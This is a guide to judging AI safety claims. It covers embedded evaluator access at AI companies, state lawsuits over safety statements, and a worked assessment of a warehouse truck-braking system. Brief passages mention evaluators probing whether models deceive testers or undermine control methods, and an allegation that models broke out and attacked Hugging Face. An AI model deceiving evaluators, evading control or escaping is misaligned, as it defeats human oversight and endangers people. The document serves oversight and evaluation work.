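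An outsider can conclude that a knowledgeable group, which the company didn't pay, saw internal evidence and reached this estimate, but can't check the reasoning because most of the best evidence is missing. Redactions needn't be so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

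METR also published a partial disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that reviewers can publish unwelcome findings.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR provides real oversight, arguing that it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

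The published disagreement partly answers the objection about independence, but not the one about authority. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. The objection about staffing also has some force, since the eleven-week study took about half a year's work by one person. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

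### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The terms are narrower than that. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. It states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and sets out the main conditions:

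- OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but covers computing costs and provides equipment.
- OpenAI must approve the staff who take part.
- Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one.

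The last condition limits the public conclusions most. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, the public report could not include the result, and customers would learn only about released models. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so the finding would still reach people who can question the company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether AI models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of this work.

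NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

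Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but customers may keep using a faulty product until the problem is published or fixed. Any report should therefore give the date the assessor told the company about the problem.

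These agreements do not yet support any conclusion about OpenAI's safety, because the assessments have so far only been announced. A vendor whose filter uses an OpenAI model can't cite them as evidence that the filter works, and even a favourable report wouldn't change that, since none of the four is testing the filter.

### When a safety claim leads to court

Several US states have sued OpenAI over its public statements about safety. They rely partly on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers.

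Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its Attorney General sued under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The state alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts and requests penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

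On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), also covers the states' accusations about hacking by AI agents.

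California followed with a lawsuit on 16 November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that OpenAI "endangered the public". Wells' *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026) reports California's argument that OpenAI tested its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight, and that this made it foreseeable that they would break out and attack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

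The states still have to prove their allegations, but the Florida suit shows that a company's internal warnings can become evidence against its advertising. A vendor therefore takes a risk if its brochure contradicts its test reports.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for harm to children. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving one is not evidence against a company's products.

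A buyer shouldn't count on a regulator for a remedy. The FTC's settlement with Evolv let certain schools cancel their contracts, but only two years after the stabbing. Writing the restated claim into the contract as a warranty, with its version, assumptions and result, is safer. If the vendor promises in writing that release 4.1 detects at least 95% of the listed weapons at a stated false alarm rate, the school can test that promise itself, without having to argue with the vendor about what "safe" or "verified" meant.

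## A worked assessment, from the claim to the decision to buy

Before writing a vendor's claim into a contract, a buyer has to work out what the evidence supports. The product below is invented, and so are its figures, except those attributed to a named source.

A vendor sells a camera system that brakes warehouse trucks when somebody is too close. Each truck also has a driver. The brochure calls the system "formally verified and 99.98% reliable". The buyer runs 20 trucks at up to 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), and they come within 5 m of a person about 50,000 times a year. The vendor calls each of these events an encounter. Its file contains:

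- (a) a machine-checked proof that the system sends a stop command within 0.1 seconds whenever its detector, a neural network, reports a person within 5 m
- (b) a log of 1,000,000 simulated encounters, in which the detector missed 200 people
- (c) a record of 600 real encounters at the vendor's own site, with no misses

### From a report to a stopped truck

The proof is useful because it rules out software faults that would delay or lose the stop command. But it applies only after the detector has reported somebody, so it would still hold if the detector never reported anyone.

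The truck also has to stop in time. According to the stopping-distance formula, a truck that brakes at 1 m/s² travels 0.3 m before the command and 4.5 m while braking, for a total of 4.8 m, which just fits within 5 m. On a wet floor, the truck brakes at only 0.8 m/s² and needs 5.9 m, so it would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it hit somebody standing 5 m away.

The vendor's calculation also leaves out the time the brakes take to respond. ISO's *Powered industrial trucks and tractors* (2010) explains how the international standards body came to include this delay in its stopping distances for such vehicles. Measured delays varied widely between trucks, and ISO settled on 0.54 seconds for its formulas. With that figure, 5 m is too short on either floor:

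| Part of the stop, from 3 m/s | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the command (0.1 s) | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Brake response (0.54 s) | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| Braking | 4.5 m | 5.6 m |
| Total | 6.4 m | 7.5 m |

The buyer should measure the delay on its own trucks. It should also ask how long the detector takes to report a person who comes into view, since the proof covers only the time after the report.

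Stronger brakes may not help, because the tests behind ISO's report showed that braking too hard can shift the load, drop it or make the truck unstable. The vendor could make the system react at 8 m, but file (c) covers only people within 5 m, and the truck would stop more often for people in no danger.

The remaining option is to drive more slowly. On the wet floor, a truck can travel at up to 2.3 m/s and still stop for someone standing 5 m ahead, but the limit falls to 1.2 m/s if the person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. No speed limit helps much if someone steps out from behind a rack 1 m ahead, which is a reason to keep people and trucks apart. *RR1084 Forklift truck reverse sensor systems assessment*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends considering separation first. HSE tested ultrasonic and radar sensors on forklifts and found them useful for stopping the truck,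 but some arrangements had blind spots through which a pedestrian could approach undetected.

### What the two miss rates support

The brochure's 99.98% comes from the simulator, where the detector missed 0.02% of people. Chance has little effect on this figure because it comes from a million encounters, but the file contains no matched trials to show that the simulator resembles a warehouse. By the 3/n rule, the 600 real encounters support only the claim that the miss rate is under 0.5%. The buyer would have 10 misses a year at 0.02% and 250 at 0.5%.

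The clean run at the vendor's site does little to settle which figure is closer. If the detector missed 0.2% of people, ten times the advertised rate, it would still have a 30% chance of missing no one in 600 encounters. To show 0.02% directly, the vendor would need about 15,000 clean encounters.

The simulated miss rate also depends on who appeared in the simulation. Suppose the log lists 2,000 crouching people, and 160 of the 200 misses were among them. The detector then missed 8% of crouching people and 0.004% of everyone else. If 5% of the people near the buyer's trucks are crouching to reach low shelves, the expected miss rate is about 0.4%, or 200 misses a year.

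Clothing could matter as much as posture. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time tests of automatic braking in three cars. Two didn't slow at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips on its limbs, while the third avoided it in almost every run. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by AAA, a US motoring organisation, the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. These tests involved cars on dark roads, so the warehouse system may do better, but its buyer should find out whether anyone in the 600 encounters wore a reflective vest.

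The buyer should also ask what counts as a miss. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) defines this precisely for an emergency braking system for cars that runs only in a simulator. One requirement limits missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 m. Another requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in at most one image. A detector can therefore fail on single images and still detect the person in time. Conversely, the warehouse vendor may count it as a success when its detector first reports someone at 2 m, too late for the truck to stop.

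Finally, the file has no count of false stops. Borg and colleagues treat braking for a "ghost" as a serious hazard, partly because the driver can't counteract it. In a warehouse, an unnecessary stop could throw a pallet off the forks.

### The claim as the file supports it

The brochure's phrase covers three separate results, so the restated claim needs three sentences and a list of what is missing:

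*In release 2.4, a stop command follows within 0.1 seconds of any report of a person within 5 m, as the vendor's engineers showed by machine-checked proof under the listed assumptions. In the vendor's simulator, the detector missed 200 of 1,000,000 people. At the vendor's site, it missed none in 600 encounters, which supports a miss rate under 0.5% in similar conditions. The vendor has not shown that the truck stops in time at 3 m/s, how often it stops without cause, or how the system performs in the buyer's warehouse.*

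This assumes that all three pieces of evidence concern release 2.4, which the auditor should confirm from the build records.

### The assurance case

The restated claim is accurate, but the buyer can't tell from it whether the evidence shows that the truck is safe. An assurance case shows this by breaking one main claim into smaller ones and linking each to its evidence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) names three elements: requirements, arguments and evidence. It describes the Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing them that uses a diamond to mark any claim not yet supported.

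Suppose the buyer's managers decide that the system may fail in at most 0.2% of encounters, or 100 a year, as long as drivers keep watching and the existing barriers stay in place. The main claim is then: *in this warehouse, the system stops the truck before it reaches a person in at least 99.8% of encounters, without creating a new danger.* It depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | State |
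|---|---|---|
| The detector reports people early enough | Files (b) and (c) | Partly supported, but only for the vendor's site, and without the distance at each report |
| A stop command follows each report within 0.1 s | File (a) | Supported, once the auditor has rerun the proof and matched it to the installed program |
| The truck then stops in time | A calculation for a dry floor | False at 3 m/s, but plausible at lower speeds |
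| Stopping creates no new danger | None | Unsupported |
| These claims stay true during use | None | Unsupported |

The main claim needs all five, so the proof can't make up for the brakes. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a review of evidence about robots, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also advise against merging different kinds of evidence into a single score. The brochure's "99.98% reliable" is such a score, since it presents one part's simulator result as the reliability of the whole system.

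A complete case can be long even for a simple product. Borg and colleagues limited their system to clear days, clean sensors, empty rural roads and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright. The method they followed still requires 34 pieces of evidence. They published the whole case, so a buyer can use it as a model of what to ask for.

### The register of assumptions

An assurance case should come with a register that lists each assumption, who is responsible for it, and how someone would notice if it stopped being true. Tan also labels each condition by the kind of support it needs: a proof, data, a decision by an authorised person, or an engineering judgment backed by evidence.

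| Assumption | Support needed | State of the evidence | Owner | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The installed program and weights are the ones the vendor checked | Data | Nobody has compared the fingerprints | Vendor | The fingerprint differs at start-up |
| The brakes respond within 0.54 s and slow the truck by at least 0.8 m/s² | Data | The vendor assumed a dry floor and an instant response | Maintenance manager | A recorded stop is slower |
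| The detector recognises people in this warehouse's light, clothing and postures | Data | 600 encounters elsewhere | Vendor | Another sensor records a person whom the detector missed |
| The camera is clean and points the right way | Engineering judgment and data | None | Shift supervisor | A test target at the charging station goes undetected |
| Loads stay on the forks in an automatic stop | Data | None | Vendor | A load shifts |
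| Nobody can step out close in front of a truck | Authorised decision about routes and barriers | None | Warehouse manager | A first report at under 5 m |
| Drivers keep watching | Authorised decision and observation | None | Warehouse manager | Drivers brake later than before |

Training alone may not ensure that the last assumption holds. Tan cites a review which found that both experts and beginners become complacent when they work with automation.

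The buyer should also ask whether the camera has a safety rating. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a park-cleaning robot whose camera detected the test objects, including a child-sized dummy, in most trials. The camera had no safety rating, so its collision avoidance was an uncertified extra, and only the bumper served as a safety function. If the warehouse camera has no rating either, the buyer should not let it replace a barrier or a certified sensor.

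Questions that nobody has investigated, such as what the detector does when two people stand close together, belong on a separate list. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, calls this list a register of residual unknowns and suggests that entries can expire. The buyer might tolerate an unknown during three months of low-speed use but insist on an answer before the whole fleet uses the system.

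### Reject, run a trial or accept with conditions

The case for rejecting the system is that it fails on a wet floor by the vendor's own figures, and the brochure overstates the evidence. But if the trucks have no such system now, rejecting it leaves the drivers without help. HSE receives reports of about 500 incidents a year involving moving forklifts.

How much the system would help depends on whether it misses the same people the drivers miss. Suppose the drivers overlook one person in 1,000, which is 50 a year. If the detector missed 0.5% of those 50, the driver and the detector would both miss the same person about once every four years. But people who are hard for a driver to see, such as someone crouching in a dim aisle, may also be hard for a camera to see. If the detector missed 10% of the 50, both would miss the same person five times a year.

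The buyer could **accept with conditions** by installing the system on every truck, limiting the trucks' speed and requiring the vendor to supply the missing evidence later. This protects the most people if the system works, and it makes sense where walkways already separate people from trucks. But the buyer would have paid before knowing whether to expect 10 misses a year or 250, and the vendor would have less reason to supply the evidence quickly.

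**A limited trial** takes time and supervision, but it produces the evidence that the file lacks. It is the best choice here because most of the open questions concern the buyer's own floor, staff and lighting. If the vendor refuses a trial or won't release the failures from its simulator, the buyer should reject the product.

The trial could use five trucks for three months, which would give about 3,100 encounters. In the first month, the system would run without braking, so a false detection couldn't stop a truck and throw off its load. The vendor and the maintenance manager would then test full stops with loaded trucks on the wet floor before the system was allowed to brake. Once it was braking, trucks would be limited to 1.2 m/s in aisles where people walk.

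To establish ground truth, workers could wear radio tags that record their distance from each truck, and somebody could check a sample of the readings against ceiling cameras. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring safety and success together. If a truck passes 30 cm from a worker and then delivers its pallet, the delivery counts as an "unsafe success", which would not show up in a record of deliveries and injuries.

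The buyer should agree the pass mark beforehand, and it should allow some misses. A detector that missed only 0.02% of people would have just a 54% chance of getting through 3,100 encounters without a miss. Allowing two misses raises its chance of passing to 97% and still supports a miss rate of about 0.2%, the managers' limit. A detector that missed 0.5% of people would almost never pass.

### Terms for the contract

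The contract for the trial, and for any later purchase, should turn the register into duties:

- **Claim.** The vendor warrants the restated claim for a named release, and the contract includes the register and the pass mark.
- **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of new weights, software or cameras, and installs nothing without the buyer's consent.
- **Records.** The buyer keeps the logs and tag data, and the vendor can't edit them. Dykstra warns that accountability collapses when the system that acts also controls the evidence about its actions.
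- **Stop conditions.** The trial stops if a truck touches anybody, if a load falls during an automatic stop or if the detector misses a third person.
- **Recovery.** Before the trial starts, the vendor demonstrates that it can restore the previous release or switch the system off without disabling the ordinary brakes.
- **New checks.** The vendor pays for checks that its own changes make necessary, and the buyer pays if it changes the floor or the layout.
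- **Exit.** The buyer gets its money back if the system fails the trial or the vendor withholds a failure report.

Tan's framework usefully sets the default status to "not ready" and keeps the existing process in place until every condition on the list has adequate evidence. Until then, the warehouse continues to rely on its drivers and barriers, and doesn't remove a barrier just because it now has a camera.

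### Monitors and new checks

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, found that safety-critical fields combine safety cases with monitoring and renewed certification instead of relying on a single approval. The warning signs in the register are a start, but somebody has to act on them. Yang and colleagues list five things to specify for each monitored condition. For the wet floor, they might be:

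1. **Assumption:** the truck slows by at least 0.8 m/s².
2. **Signal:** an accelerometer reading at every full stop, and a test stop at the start of each shift.
3. **Threshold:** any reading below 0.8 m/s².
4. **Response and deadline:** all trucks in that area drop to 0.8 m/s within a minute.
5. **Authority:** the shift supervisor lifts the limit after a successful test stop.

This monitor can't detect a puddle that no truck has braked on, so the buyer should still keep some distance in reserve. The register also needs an entry for what happens when the monitor fails, such as when the battery in a worker's tag runs out.

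Some researchers want such readings to update the assurance case automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes indicators that raise or lower confidence in a claim while the system runs. A drop in confidence can alert an auditor early, but the buyer still needs fixed limits at which the trucks slow down or stop.

A change doesn't always invalidate everything. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework that records which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on, so that engineers can repeat only the affected checks. For the warehouse, the list might look like this:

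| Change | Evidence that can remain | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detector weights | The proof, if the rest of the program is the same, and the braking tests | Simulation, detection trials and false stops |
| New site | The proof | Detection trials, braking tests, blind spots and walking routes |
| New floor or cleaning product | The proof and most detection results | Braking tests, and some detection trials if the floor is shinier |
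| Heavier loads or different tyres | The proof and the detection results | Braking tests with the new loads or tyres |
| New work clothes | The proof and the braking tests | Detection trials with the new clothes |
| Longer detection distance | The braking tests | The proof with the new distance, detection trials and false stops |

An auditor can test whether anyone would notice a change. Dykstra suggests making one on purpose and timing how long the organisation takes to recognise that its old evidence no longer applies. For example, the auditor could load a different weights file into a parked truck. If nobody raises the alarm for two weeks, a real change of this kind across the fleet would affect about 1,900 encounters before anyone noticed.

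### When a truck fails to stop in time

Even a good trial will miss some problems, so the buyer needs a procedure for failures. Krentsel and colleagues describe a loop in which people use evidence from real use to correct the specification, the environment model or the tests, as well as the product. Suppose that in the fourth month a truck touches a worker's leg. The loop has five steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. The supervisor saves the images, tag data, software version and brake readings, and somebody measures the floor before it dries.
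2. Find out what has to change: the product, the specification, the environment model, the tests or a safeguard around the truck.
3. Revise whatever was wrong.
4. Repeat the proof, simulations and trials that depend on it.
5. Return to service gradually, starting with one or two trucks, with stop conditions and a tested way back.

The second step matters most because the same injury can have different causes. If the detector reported the worker at 5 m and the truck slid on a floor wetter than any in the tests, the cause was a model gap. The engineers should then correct the braking figure and lower the speed, since better detector weights wouldn't have helped.

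If the truck stopped in time but its load slid off and hit the worker, the problem was a requirement gap, because the specification included a stop command but didn't mention the load. The managers have to decide what a safe stop is before the engineers can prove or test that the truck stops safely.

If the detector missed a kneeling worker in a reflective vest, the simulator and the trials probably contained too few such people. The vendor should add more to both and retrain the detector. If the vendor retrains it only on images of this accident, the detector may learn to recognise that scene and still miss the next kneeling worker.

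If the command came 0.3 seconds after the report, the proof seems to be wrong. The auditor should first check whether the truck was running the proved program, then look for a fault in the trusted base.

Krentsel and colleagues also recommend recording each lesson with its evidence, its scope, an owner and a condition for reviewing it. Otherwise the warehouse may still limit its trucks to 0.8 m/s years after it has replaced the slippery floor, or lift the limit without knowing why it was there.

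### Questions for a buyer or auditor

These questions apply to most AI safety products. The warehouse vendor could probably answer the ones about its proof well, but it has no answers yet about false stops or braking at the buyer's site.

| Kind of check | Question | Sign of a good answer | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1. What did you check, in which version, and against what? | One sentence with the property, version, method, assumptions, checker and result | "The whole platform is verified" |
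| Claim | 2. What have you not checked? | A written list with owners and dates | "We know of no gaps" |
| Proof | 3. Can we rerun the proof and match it to the product we will receive? | Proof files, exact versions and matching fingerprints | A certificate or a slide |
| Proof | 4. What does the proof assume? | A list of axioms, conditions and unfinished steps | "Nothing, it's mathematics" |
| Specification | 5. Who compared the specification with what we need? | Our own staff tried examples, and some of them led to changes | The engineers who wrote it approved it |
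| Specification | 6. What happens to the proof if you break the product on purpose? | The proof fails, and the vendor can show it | Nobody has tried |
| AI model | 7. Does the proof cover the AI model, and what do you repeat when its weights change? | A clear boundary and a dated report for the current weights | "The model improves all the time" |
| Physical behaviour | 8. Which physical limits does safety depend on, and who measured them here? | Figures with units, measured on our equipment in bad conditions | "The brakes are adequate" |
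| Simulation | 9. How closely does the simulator match real trials? | Errors for each condition, and a tolerance set in advance | Realistic pictures |
| Simulation | 10. Which scenarios failed, and how common are they at our site? | Every failure, with rates we can reweight | A very large number of scenarios |
| Field evidence | 11. How many real trials were there, where, and how many failed? | All trials counted, with an upper limit on the failure rate | "No incidents so far" |
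| Field evidence | 12. How do you know what the product missed? | An independent record of what happened | No customer has complained |
| Field evidence | 13. How many false alarms were there at the same setting? | Both error rates from the same trials | A single accuracy figure |
| Checker | 14. Who paid for the check, chose the tests and could change the report? | Named people, contract terms and a list of earlier tests | "Independently tested", without a report |
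| Use after purchase | 15. Which changes end the claim, who watches for them, and what happens then? | Limits, named owners and a fallback that somebody has tested | "Updates are automatic" |
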